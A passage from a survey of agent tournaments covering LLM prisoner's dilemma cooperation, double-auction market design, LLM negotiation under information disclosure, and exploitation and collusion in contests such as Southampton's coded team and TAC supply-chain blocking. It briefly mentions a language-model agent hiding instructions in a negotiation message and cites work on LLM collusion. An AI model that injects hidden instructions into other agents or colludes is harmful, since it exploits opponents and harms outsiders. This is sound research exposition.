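| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the combined version produced the most cooperation, mainly between teammates. But the goal in the prompt also changed, from the highest personal score for agents without teams to the highest group and personal score for those in the combined version. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points to their team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent aiming for a high team score should therefore cooperate with its teammates even if there is no rival team.

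In opening moves, when the agents did not know whom they were facing, cooperation also rose from 27 to 39 percent for Qwen3 and from 29 to 43 percent for Phi-4. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so the group goal may explain this increase as well. To measure the effect of rivalry itself, an experiment would have to keep the group goal and remove the other team.

### Model generations

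Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with randomised, neutral labels. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3.

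By contrast, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, however, so size may matter as much as generation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for its larger models. A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, also reports that the smaller models within a series defected more in a round robin of more than 100 models.

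The same model can also behave very differently from one study to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longest games but 28.5 percent in Affonso's. The opponents, the labels and the players' knowledge of the last round all differed, so neither figure is a stable property of the model. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents.

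### Reasoning or recall

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models they tested reason about the "shadow of the future", the effect that possible later rounds have on a player's choice now. In a sample of the models' explanations, about 95 percent of Gemini's and 76 percent of OpenAI's referred to how long the game might last. Gemini almost always defected in the tournament where each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round. In one case, it miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. They take this mistake as a sign that the calculation influenced the move. But in the same explanation, Gemini recommends Tit for Tat by name and praises it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, much as Axelrod did.

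Changing the chance that the game ends rules out only the simplest form of recall, in which a model always plays the famous winning strategy. A model could also have learned from the literature that cooperation needs a long future, and applied that rule. A better test changes both the features of the game that should affect a rational player and those that should not. A player that works from the payoffs should respond to the temptation to defect and the length of the game, but not to the game's name. One that relies on a familiar description may play differently when the wording changes and miss a change in the rules.

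Several models pass the first part of this test. When Pal and colleagues used unfamiliar payoffs and gradually reduced the payoff from cooperating, GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, while Claude kept the same strategy until cooperation no longer produced any joint gain. They also asked the models to base decisions on the previous two rounds, a much less studied case, and three of the five models produced equilibrium strategies. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A single memorised strategy can't easily explain these adjustments.

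The second part of the test gives less reason for confidence. Disguising the game changed the strategies that models wrote, and *More at Stake* reports that the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did. Neutral labels also may not hide the game. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a model given 80 rounds of history mentioned tit for tat in its reasoning. A model might also recognize the game from Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

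Some language models adjust to the length of an unnamed game and others ignore it, so the claim that language models reason about the shadow of the future is too broad. The experiments so far can't distinguish whether the models that adjust are working out the answer afresh or correctly applying a principle they learned. Testing them with payoffs that make the usual advice wrong would help. If exploiting a cooperator earned 8 points instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4 points each a round, more than the 3 from constant cooperation. Researchers could also make small changes to the game's chance of ending, around the point where cooperation stops being worthwhile, and compare moves made with and without a written explanation.

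## Market rules tested by trading agents

Researchers have used trading tournaments to find out how well different sets of market rules turn selfish offers into useful trades. A market needs many more rules than Axelrod's contests, where the organiser had to set only a few, such as the length of a match and what the players knew about it. Market rules include how to match offers and what fees to charge.

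### A continuous double auction, step by step

In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can make or accept offers at any moment. The New York Stock Exchange and many other exchanges use a variant of it. The market keeps unmatched offers in two queues, one for buyers' bids and one for sellers' asks. When a new bid is at least as high as the lowest waiting ask, the buyer and seller trade immediately.

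Suppose that three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit. Each knows only its own value or cost.

| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | X | 2 |
| B | 8 | Y | 4 |
| C | 5 | Z | 7 |

If trades take place at the price of the offer that was already waiting, a day might go like this:

1. Z asks 9 and C bids 3. The bid is below the ask, so both offers wait.
2. A bids 6, and Z lowers its ask to 8.
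3. A raises its bid to 8 and trades with Z. A gains 2 and Z gains 1.
4. X asks 6 and B bids 6. B gains 2 and X gains 4.
5. Y asks 4.5 and C raises its bid to 4.5. Each gains half a unit.

The traders have gained 10 in total. They could have gained 12 if A and B had bought from X and Y, and C and Z had not traded. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the traders realise, so here it is 10/12, or 83 percent. Prices only divide the gain from each trade between buyer and seller, so efficiency depends entirely on who trades.

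At a price of 6, only A and B would want to buy, and only X and Y would want to sell. This is a market-clearing price, because buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Below, "competitive" traders are those who would trade at that price, and "uncompetitive" traders are the rest, here C and Z. The market lost 2 units of gain because Z, an uncompetitive seller, traded with A before X or Y could.

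### Traders that bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested whether high efficiency comes from clever traders or from the rules of the market by replacing people with programs that made random offers. One version could offer any price, even at a loss. In the other, a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not ask less than its cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) reprints the average efficiency in five markets with different values and costs.

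| Market | Random offers | Random offers, no losses allowed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

A ban on losses was enough to bring random traders close to 100 percent efficiency, and in the fifth market they did better than people. The ban works because it limits each trader's offers according to its value or cost. A buyer with a value of 10 can bid up to 10, while one with a value of 5 can bid only up to 5. Buyers with high values therefore tend to bid more and trade earlier, and sellers with low costs tend to ask for less and also trade earlier.

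The result is about total gains and provides much less information about prices. Niu and Parsons report an objection by Cliff and Bruten, who showed that random traders' average price comes close to the market-clearing price only when supply and demand respond to price about equally strongly. Cliff and Bruten's own traders adjusted their profit margins after seeing which offers succeeded. In some markets, these traders' earnings differed from theoretical predictions by about a tenth as much as random traders' earnings did. Some learning therefore affects how the gains are divided, even where it adds little to the total.

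Researchers also dispute whether the ban on losses belongs to the market or to the traders. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that the random traders are more rational than their name suggests, since they make only trades that leave them better off. For a designer of markets for software agents, the answer depends on who enforces the ban. Language models do not always follow it on their own. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents bargain over a single item. In 13 of 270 negotiations, an agent tried to accept a price at which it would lose money, although it knew its own value or cost. In 11 of those cases, the agent had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The experiment's software blocked all 13 deals.

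### The Santa Fe tournament

Random traders show what a market's rules achieve without strategy, which leaves open what happens when traders look for ways to profit from the rules. In 1990, the Santa Fe Institute invited researchers and people from industry to submit trading programs for a double auction, with prizes proportional to the programs' profits. Thirty programs took part.

The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, waited while other traders narrowed the gap between the best bid and the best ask, then took the deal once the gap was small enough. The runner-up worked in much the same way. Rust, Miller and Palmer report in *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market* that this simple rule of thumb outperformed programs that used statistical forecasts, explicit optimisation or learning algorithms.

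Rust and colleagues also found that prices typically converged and that trades were nearly 100 percent efficient. In Niu and Parsons's account, efficiency was somewhat lower than in markets with human traders and reached about 97 percent only after the organisers removed the last-placed programs. By either account, the double auction worked well with a varied group of selfish traders.

Rust and colleagues also ran an evolutionary version of the tournament in which profitable programs gained copies. Kaplan's winning program did best while the different types were about equally common, so it spread. Once it was the majority, market efficiency fell and the population fluctuated repeatedly. Park, Durfee and Birmingham (2011), in *Use of Markov Chains to Design an Agent Bidding Strategy*, took the program's weakness against copies of itself as a reason to test their own trading program against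 itself.

Kaplan's program relied on other traders to reveal what prices they would accept, so, like Extort-2, it did badly against copies of itself. In the six-trader example, if all six wait for someone else to narrow the gap, nobody makes the first offers, and the traders may realise none of the 12 units of possible gain.

The same auction rules can look excellent with one mix of trading programs and poor with another, and a successful tournament may change the mix, since people copy winners. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, describe the winning strategy as robust over a wide range of trading environments, but a strategy's robustness does not protect the market from a change in who is trading. A better test of a market rule would repeat the contest with many copies of each leading program and report the worst efficiency along with the average.

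Niu and Parsons describe a study by Walsh and colleagues, who applied replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread, to Kaplan's strategy and two strategies that learn from past offers. The population could settle on different mixes of strategies depending on its starting mix. When the researchers slightly raised the payoff of one learning strategy, it came to dominate from most starting mixes.

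### CAT, a tournament of market designs

CAT was the Trading Agent Competition's Market Design game, in which entrants ran markets for traders supplied by the organisers. Before each trading day, entrants announced their markets' fees. Each trader then registered with one market for the day and made offers there over several rounds. At the end of the day, all entrants learned each market's profit and how many traders it had attracted.

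Some traders made random offers at prices that would not lose them money, and each of the rest used one of three strategies that learned from experience. A typical trader also learned where to trade by estimating its daily profit in each market. It usually returned to the market with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, so a market with bad rules or high fees would gradually lose its traders.

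Niu, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us*, examined the programs from the first contest and sorted their rules into types. The main ones were:

| Type of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Accepting | Admit every offer, or only offers better than an estimated market-clearing price |
| Matching | Match only traders who appear competitive, or make as many trades as possible |
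| Clearing | Match offers as they arrive, or wait until the end of a round |
| Pricing | Set the price halfway between bid and ask, or favour the side with fewer offers |
| Charging | Charge for registration, information, each offer or each trade, or take a share of traders' profits |

A market's score for a day was the average of its share of all registered traders, its share of all the markets' profits, and the proportion of offers it matched. A market that had 30 percent of the traders, made 20 percent of the profits and matched 90 percent of offers would score (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.47.

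This formula favours a high success rate, because markets compete for fixed totals of traders and profits, but every market can match all its offers. In a contest of eight markets, a market with average shares that matches all its offers scores about 0.42, and four fifths of that comes from its success rate.

The score does not include efficiency and can conflict with it. If the six traders above make honest offers, a market that maximises the number of trades can match all of them but realises only 10 of the 12 units of gain. A market that matches only A, B, X and Y realises all 12 but leaves a third of the offers unmatched and scores worse.

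### What the successful markets did

Niu and colleagues reran the contest with eight of the original programs, 400 traders and 500 trading days, and averaged the results of ten games. The 2007 champion, IAMwildCAT, won again with about 0.48 points a day. PSUCAT, the original runner-up, was second with 0.42, and Mertacor was last with 0.20.

IAMwildCAT and Mertacor both tried to increase the number of trades by matching competitive traders with uncompetitive ones. IAMwildCAT did this only late in the day, when most competitive traders had already found good partners. As it used this method for more of the day, its success rate approached 100 percent, but its efficiency dropped by 5 percent. Mertacor used the method more generally, which reduced competitive traders' profits, and many of them left. The matching rule was only part of the reason for Mertacor's poor result. Its program also ignored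 unmatched offers after each round of matching, which stopped the traders who had made them from making new ones.

Different fees drove away different traders. Registration fees mainly removed uncompetitive traders, who trade too rarely to justify a flat fee. IAMwildCAT charged nothing for about the first 85 days, then introduced a registration fee, which left it with traders who were easier to match. Fees on profits mostly hurt the traders who make profits. Throughout the game, PersianCat took 100 percent of the difference between each trader's offer and the final price, and its competitive traders soon went elsewhere.

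MANX copied the fees of whichever markets were leading. This worked early on, when all the markets had similar customers. Later, the same fee had different effects in different markets, and the copied fees stopped working. IAMwildCAT instead calculated the fees it needed to reach a profit target, and its results were steadier when rivals changed their fees.

IAMwildCAT and another market, jackaroo, also raised their fees sharply in the last days of the game. The end date was known in advance, so losing traders at that point would do them little harm, just as defecting in the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma carries little risk. The scoring rule limited the benefit of raising fees because it counted only a market's share of each day's profits, not the amount. In the original contest, the organisers also kept secret which days would count towards the score.

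IAMwildCAT differed from its rivals in matching, pricing, fees and record-keeping, so the reruns cannot show how much each rule contributed.

Even the champion's position depended on which markets it competed against. Niu and colleagues played every pair of markets against each other and added MetroCat, a market they had written. Each row of the table shows a market's average daily score against the opponents named at the top.

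| Market | Against IAMwildCAT | Against PSUCAT | Against PersianCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroCat | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| IAMwildCAT | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| PSUCAT | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| PersianCat | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

IAMwildCAT beat PSUCAT, PSUCAT beat PersianCat, and PersianCat, which had come sixth in the contest, beat IAMwildCAT. The last score was 0.62 to 0.61, so that win may be due to chance. MetroCat beat all eight of the 2007 markets with a fairly simple design. It was a continuous double auction that used past offers to estimate how likely a new offer was to find a match, and rejected those that were unlikely to. Uncompetitive traders could stay without lowering its success rate, and their presence helped its market share.

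### Searching for rules automatically

Researchers could use a computer to recombine the rules in the entrants' programs. Earlier searches had varied only one part of an auction. Cliff, for example, varied the probability that the next offer would come from a seller, and found that prices converged faster at a setting that matched no existing type of auction.

Niu, Cai and Parsons (2018), in *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design*, searched over whole markets, treating each accepting, matching, clearing or pricing rule as a building block. Some blocks had continuous settings. For example, one matching rule's setting ran from −1 (no trades) through 0 (only apparently competitive traders matched) to 1 (as many trades as possible). The program assembled markets from these blocks, entered them in CAT games and scored each block by how well the markets containing it performed. It then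 tried combinations of the better blocks more often and kept the best markets it found.

The strongest of these markets beat known strong entrants. The markets also had desirable economic properties when they ran without rivals, which is more encouraging because a search like this could easily produce a market that exploits CAT's scoring formula or its particular traders. But they still served the same standard kinds of trader. Letting the traders evolve too would be a harder test, since a strategy like Kaplan's might appear in response to the new rules.

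### What happens when traders know each other's values

A market's rules also determine what traders know about one another. More information might help them find good trades, but each side also learns how much it could demand. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten language models in a double auction. Each run had three buyers and three sellers, all run by copies of the same model.

Each trader in the auction submitted one sealed offer and could not revise it. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two offers if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and matching stopped at the first pair whose bid was below its ask. In one version, traders knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows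 efficiency across 30 markets for five of the models.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models realised less of the possible gain when they had exact information, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash realised more. The offers still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and efficiency would have been above 99 percent if every profitable pair had traded. But sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asks.

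The reason is clearest with one buyer and one seller. If A's value is 10 and X's cost is 2, X might ask 9 because it knows A would still gain at that price, while A bids 3 because it knows X would still profit. They then don't trade, and lose a joint gain of 8. Any price from 2 to 10 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have no way to agree on one. An ask of 10 and a bid of 2 is also an equilibrium, and it produces no trade. The models' losses could therefore come from a failure to coordinate rather than from bad reasoning.

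*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that, in experiments with people, complete information alone did not stop prices from converging, but giving some traders market power did. Erdogan and colleagues' traders were language models and had only one chance to name a price, so either difference might explain the contrasting results. Running the same models in a continuous auction, where a seller that asks too much can lower its price, would help separate the two explanations.

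Who receives the information also matters. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values and costs only to buyers, the sellers' share of the gains fell for all four models they tested, and it rose when only sellers had the information. Cason and Plott, in *Forced information disclosure and the fallacy of transparency in markets*, similarly found that when people negotiated privately, forcing one side to reveal its preferences put that side at a disadvantage.

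As in the Santa Fe tournament, the result depended on which agents traded with each other. When Erdogan and colleagues had one model control the buyers and another control the sellers, exact information reduced efficiency in all six pairings, by about 5 to 15 percentage points. Three of those pairings included Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model that had gained from exact information when it traded with copies of itself. A designer who tested only that model against itself would have chosen the wrong disclosure rule for a mixed market.

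Disclosing traders' exact values sometimes works better than secrecy. In a separate game, two agents exchanged goods they valued differently. With two types of good, disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. With ten types, there were far more possible exchanges, and disclosure helped nine of the ten models. It also helped when a third agent, instructed to maximise the total gain, received the exact values and proposed the exchange. Detailed information helps agents find good trades, but it does the most harm when it goes to traders who can easily find the trade without it and use it to demand a larger share.

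Erdogan and colleagues' error estimates cover differences between markets but not how much a model's answers vary when it sees the same prompt again. The large falls for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are therefore better evidence than Claude Sonnet 5's drop of less than 2 points. The experiment also left out other ways traders can keep prices high, such as collusion among sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied such collusion with language models in continuous auctions.

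### Trading programs written by language models

A market designer who wants to test new rules needs a varied field of capable traders, and human entrants are slow and hard to recruit. Language models could write the trading programs instead. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) compared 40 such programs with 17 written by people before ChatGPT existed. Students on a 2020 postgraduate course, who had two to three weeks for the task, wrote 12 of the human programs. Staff at the same university wrote the other five, which were simple programs included for comparison.

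The programs ran rival delivery companies. In each match, two companies bid against each other for 50 delivery jobs, one job at a time, and the lower bidder won the job and was paid its bid. The companies then planned routes for their vehicles. A good bid depended on the jobs a company had already won, since a second parcel on the same route costs little to deliver. A company might take an early job at a loss to make later jobs cheaper.

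Danassis and Goel ran 12 tournaments totaling more than 38,000 matches. Students wrote all of the top five programs, and the best of them won 97 percent of its matches. The best model-written program, by GPT-5, came sixth with 85 percent. Thirty-three of the 40 model-written programs finished below a simple program that estimated the average cost of a job and always bid that amount. When GPT-5 Pro tried to improve the winning student's program, the new version came tenth.

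The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because Danassis and Goel had them fix their programs until no known bugs remained but left the students' code alone and counted every crash as a loss. However, they ranked programs by matches won, so a program could do well either by raising its own profit or by reducing its rival's. They also prompted the models both to maximise profit and to win the competition, which can call for different bids.

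The model-written programs also varied widely in quality. Two that GPT-5 wrote with the same prompting method won 75 and 22 percent of their matches. A designer who relied on a few such programs to test a market rule might approve one that a determined student could exploit. All four models that wrote the original 40 programs date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to what current models can do. Designers can check newer models by adding some strong human-written programs to the tournament and seeing whether those programs still win.

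## Exploiting the rules, alone and by collusion

Entrants competing for points have a reason to look for gains that a rule's designer did not foresee. Pursuing these gains may harm other entrants, people outside the game, or the purpose of the contest.

### Whom exploitation hurts

The simplest target is a weak opponent. The trained strategies in Knight and colleagues' largest tournament kept defecting against programs that never retaliated. A language-model agent can also exploit a weak opponent with words, for example by hiding instructions in a negotiation message. Opponents can defend themselves by playing better, so the organiser may not need to act.

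A gap in the rules persists even when opponents improve, because they will use it too. In the CAT tournament of rival markets, IAMwildCAT raised its fees sharply in the final days, when losing customers no longer hurt it much, and only the organisers could remove that opportunity.

Agents can also make a deal that benefits all of them at someone else's expense. If two sellers agree to keep prices high, neither exploits the other, but their customers pay more.

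Two sellers can face the same payoffs as players in Axelrod's tournaments, where keeping prices high counts as cooperation and cutting them counts as defection. The reciprocity that made Tit for Tat successful would then hold their cartel together. The sellers' moves alone therefore do not show whether their cooperation is harmful.

Cooperation between agents is collusion if, compared with the agents acting separately, it leaves outsiders worse off or defeats the purpose of a rule. Two delivery companies that share a van and lower their prices are not colluding, but they would be if they agreed not to bid for each other's jobs. Some cases are harder, since a rival may lose business to the shared van and so be an outsider left worse off. Such cases have to be judged by the purpose of the rules. Market rules exist mainly to get goods to buyers cheaply, and the shared van does this, so sharing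 it is still acceptable.

### A team that fed points to its leader

In 2004 and 2005, organisers recreated Axelrod's tournaments for their twentieth anniversary. They added random errors to the players' moves and invited researchers to submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton entered 112 programs in 2004, in four groups of 28. One of the programs won, scoring 13 percent higher than the best program from outside the team.

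Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe their programs, which played in groups of one leader and many ordinary members. Every program opened a match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, which served as a code. A member that recognised its leader by this code cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Two members that recognised each other both cooperated. Members always defected against outsiders, while the winning leader played Tit for Tat against them.

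The advantage is easy to calculate if there are no errors and the opening moves are ignored. Suppose 50 honest entrants all play Tit for Tat, and a team enters one leader and ten members. The table shows the points each kind of player collects per round, summed over its 60 opponents.

| Player | From honest entrants | From members | From the leader | Total | Average per opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
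| Leader | 150 | 50 | – | 200 | 3.33 |
| Honest entrant | 147 | 10 | 3 | 160 | 2.67 |
| Member | 50 | 27 | 0 | 77 | 1.28 |

If the whole team had played honestly, everyone would have scored 180 points. Each member therefore widens the leader's advantage by 4 points a round, 2 by giving the leader 5 points instead of 3 and 2 by giving each honest entrant 1 point instead of 3. An honest player cannot make up the difference by playing better against other honest players, because those games already earn both sides the full reward for mutual cooperation.

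The member programs do badly, so one that cared about its own score would refuse its role. They serve their authors' interest, which makes the result weak evidence of how agents would behave if each pursued its own. It is also debatable whether the team defeated the contest's purpose, because the organisers had invited multiple entries to encourage new ideas, though Nick Jennings, who was on the team, used the word "collude" when the University of Southampton (2004) announced the win.

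The hard part of colluding was recognizing partners. A code has to be long enough that strangers rarely play it by accident, but short enough to leave time to collect points. Rogers and colleagues found that about seven moves worked best when there were no errors. But if each move has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, two players complete their seven-move codes correctly only 23 percent of the time. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, which include redundant moves so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Their seven-move code for 2004 could correct one error, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72 percent. A 15-move code for 2005 could correct three errors and raised the chance to 89 percent.

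Errors helped the team because they hurt its rivals more. Reciprocal strategies lose points when an error starts a series of retaliations, while team members that have recognised each other keep cooperating. When Rogers and colleagues tested a team of three against 18 other strategies, one of the three won 36 percent of the tournaments without errors and 86 percent of those in which a tenth of moves went wrong.

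### Rules that would stop a team

The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. More researchers responded by entering teams, and three different teams finished in the top four of the event without errors. Southampton won the event with errors again, this time by 5 percent. The limit of 20 was far too high, since Rogers and colleagues' tests suggest that five programs are enough to win almost every time in a field of 23.

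Limiting each person to one program would stop a lone author from building a team, but several authors could still agree on a code. The limit would also have changed who won. Slany and Kienreich report in *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* that they submitted both a team and a refined Tit for Tat, which placed first or second among individual strategies in the leagues it entered.

The organisers could instead change how they score the contest. In a comment on Bertram's post *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin objected that Southampton's claim to have won depended on the scoring method. If each team were scored by its members' average, the team in the example above would get 1.47 points, against 2.67 for honest entrants. This rule can fail when there are errors, though. In Rogers and colleagues' tests, a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round, and the best outsider scored 2.22.

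Another proposal was to repeat the tournament and remove weak programs, so that a leader would lose the members that raise its score. This works in the example, where the members would be eliminated and the leader would then score the same as everyone else. Rogers and colleagues tested such formats with a 10 percent error rate, and the table shows how often a team member won.

| Format | Team of three | Team of five |
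|---|---|---|
| Single round robin | 86% | 96% |
| High scorers gain copies | 77% | 94% |
| Remove the program with the lowest total so far | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the program with the lowest latest score | 49% | 55% |

When there were errors, the team's members were among the best-scoring programs, so removing the worst entrants often removed their rivals. Rogers and colleagues attribute the lower figures in the last row to chance, because that format eliminates a program based on one noisy round robin.

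Ignoring matches between teammates would not be enough either. The leader in the example would then average 3 points, while the members' attacks would still hold honest entrants to an average of 2.67. A more reliable method is to score every entrant only against a fixed panel of programs that the organisers choose and keep secret. If the panel consisted of honest players, the leader and its rivals would all average 3. However, the ranking would then depend on which programs the organisers chose.

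### The race to order first

Agents acting alone can also exploit a gap in the rules. The Trading Agent Competition's first supply chain game, in 2003, had such a gap in its formula for component prices. Six agents competed as computer makers for 220 simulated days. Suppliers charged half the base price when all their capacity was free, and the price rose steadily to the full base price as orders filled that capacity. Parts were therefore never cheaper than on the first day. Customers' maximum prices for a computer ranged from 75 to 125 percent of the base price of its parts, so buying parts at half price looked easily profitable.

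*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes how large first-day orders spread among the agents. In its first qualifying game, an agent called TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component. Others copied it, and by the second seeding round most of the field was ordering heavily on the first day. Each large order used up capacity and raised later prices, which gave agents even more reason to order early. But they were buying parts before they knew how many computers customers would want, and if demand turned out to be low, they cut their prices to get rid of stock.

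Estelle and colleagues had designed their agent, Deep Maize, to respond to changes in demand, so the race put them at a disadvantage. For the second semifinal, they had it ask each supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30, which was 170 days' worth of production. A supplier could not meet the deadline, so it offered a partial delivery by day 30 and the full amount later, and it reserved capacity while it waited for an answer. Rivals whose requests came next received useless offers. Deep Maize then accepted only the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units.

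The designers had foreseen this kind of blocking, so they made agents that refused offers lose priority in the suppliers' queues on later days. But most agents did their important buying on the first day, so the penalty was too weak to deter Deep Maize. During one semifinal game, a participant asked in the chat room why they couldn't get hard disks.

The effect on profits was large. Agents in the semifinal group without Deep Maize ordered an average of about 70,700 units of each component from each supplier at the start, and lost $17.5 million each. Those in the group with Deep Maize ordered about 27,400 and made $7.0 million each. The two groups also had different agents and faced different demand. Adjusted for demand, the average result per agent across all the semifinal and final games was a profit of $5.2 million when Deep Maize blocked early orders and a loss of $1.4 million when it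 did not.

Deep Maize had exploited one gap in the rules to protect itself from another, and most of its rivals benefited. It is less clear whether customers benefited. Estelle and colleagues judged the outcome by the manufacturers' profits, but the glut that caused the manufacturers' losses also made computers cheaper.

### Estimating a payoff table by simulation

The tournament could not show whether heavy early ordering was a rational response to the rules or a fashion. The supply chain game is far too complicated for anyone to write down its payoff table, as Axelrod could for the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Michael Wellman, estimated one by simulation. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method, which has four main steps:

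1. Choose a small set of strategies.
2. Run many games for each combination of strategies and record the average payoffs.
3. Treat these averages as a payoff table and search it for equilibria.
4. Add strategies that might do better, and repeat.

Estelle and colleagues used two versions of Deep Maize, one that ordered heavily on the first day and one that treated it like any other day. The six positions in the game are alike, so only the number of heavy buyers matters. That number can range from zero to six, which gave seven combinations, and they ran at least 30 games for each.

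Each additional heavy buyer reduced the group's total profit by about $21 million, yet the only stable combination had four heavy buyers and two ordinary ones. Estelle and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which all six agents choose at random with the same probabilities. Each agent ordered heavily 82 percent of the time, and the average result was a loss of $9.6 million. Rational agents could therefore keep competing in a way that hurt them all.

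Estelle and colleagues then added an agent that blocked early orders. This produced two equilibria in which agents chose their strategies at random, with average profits of $5.9 million and $7.0 million. Switching between heavy and ordinary buying could now gain an agent at most about $1 million, compared with $10.6 million before. When agents could choose among all three strategies, every stable combination included between one and three blockers. Blocking was therefore in Deep Maize's own interest, and other agents had reason to copy it.

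The number of combinations the method has to test rises quickly with the number of strategies. Six agents choosing among six strategies can form 462 combinations. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, reduced this to 56 by making the agents choose in pairs. They still ran more than 12,000 games, each of which used seven processors for an hour. Among six agents from the 2005 contest, they found no stable combination unless agents chose at random, because otherwise some agent could gain by switching. Three of the four least stable combinations consisted of a single program playing against copies of itself, a weakness shared by Kaplan's winning program at the Santa Fe Institute.

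An estimated payoff table can't include strategies the researchers haven't thought of, and it may leave out abilities that matter in the real contest. The agents that Jordan and colleagues simulated retained no information between games, whereas TacTex, which won in 2005 and 2006, learned from one game to the next.

### Successive repairs to the rules

The 2004 storage charge was one of several attempts to stop the race. The organisers also changed the suppliers' price formula and divided customers into market segments. After finding the charge too weak, Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated a charge of 320 percent a year, against a tournament average of 100 percent. Agents still committed about a third of the suppliers' total capacity on the first day and almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman concluded in *Empirical mechanism design* (2006) that no reasonable storage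 charge was likely to have worked.

The new price formula made Deep Maize's tactic unprofitable, because partial deliveries became expensive. But an agent called FreeAgent found another way to block its rivals. It bought processors on the first day like everyone else, but used its first-day requests for other parts only to tie up the suppliers. Processors made up about half the cost of a computer's parts, so FreeAgent bought its most expensive parts at low prices and paid more for the rest later.

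FreeAgent won the 2004 final with an average profit of $10.3 million. Deep Maize, one of the agents harmed, lost $5.1 million a game. It ended games with an average of about 12,000 unsold processors, many of which it could not use because it lacked the matching parts.

For 2005, the organisers made deeper changes to how suppliers behaved. Suppliers now compared the quantity each agent requested with the quantity it bought, and agents that requested far more than they bought had to wait longer and pay higher prices. Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues compared the three editions in *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*, which defines efficiency as the value the market created as a share of roughly what a central planner with full information could have achieved.

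| Edition | Efficiency in semifinals | Efficiency in final | Customer demand with no bids in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 42.2% |
| 2004 | 73.1% | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| 2005 | 84.8% | 87.7% | 19.0% |

The drop in the 2004 final is consistent with FreeAgent's blocking, which kept its rivals' factories short of parts. The improvement in 2005 has several possible causes, including a rise in suppliers' normal capacity from 500 to 550 units a day and the entrants' extra year of experience. When Jordan and colleagues ran the 2005 rules with six simple agents supplied by the organisers, efficiency was only 54.4 percent, so good rules did not produce high efficiency without capable agents.

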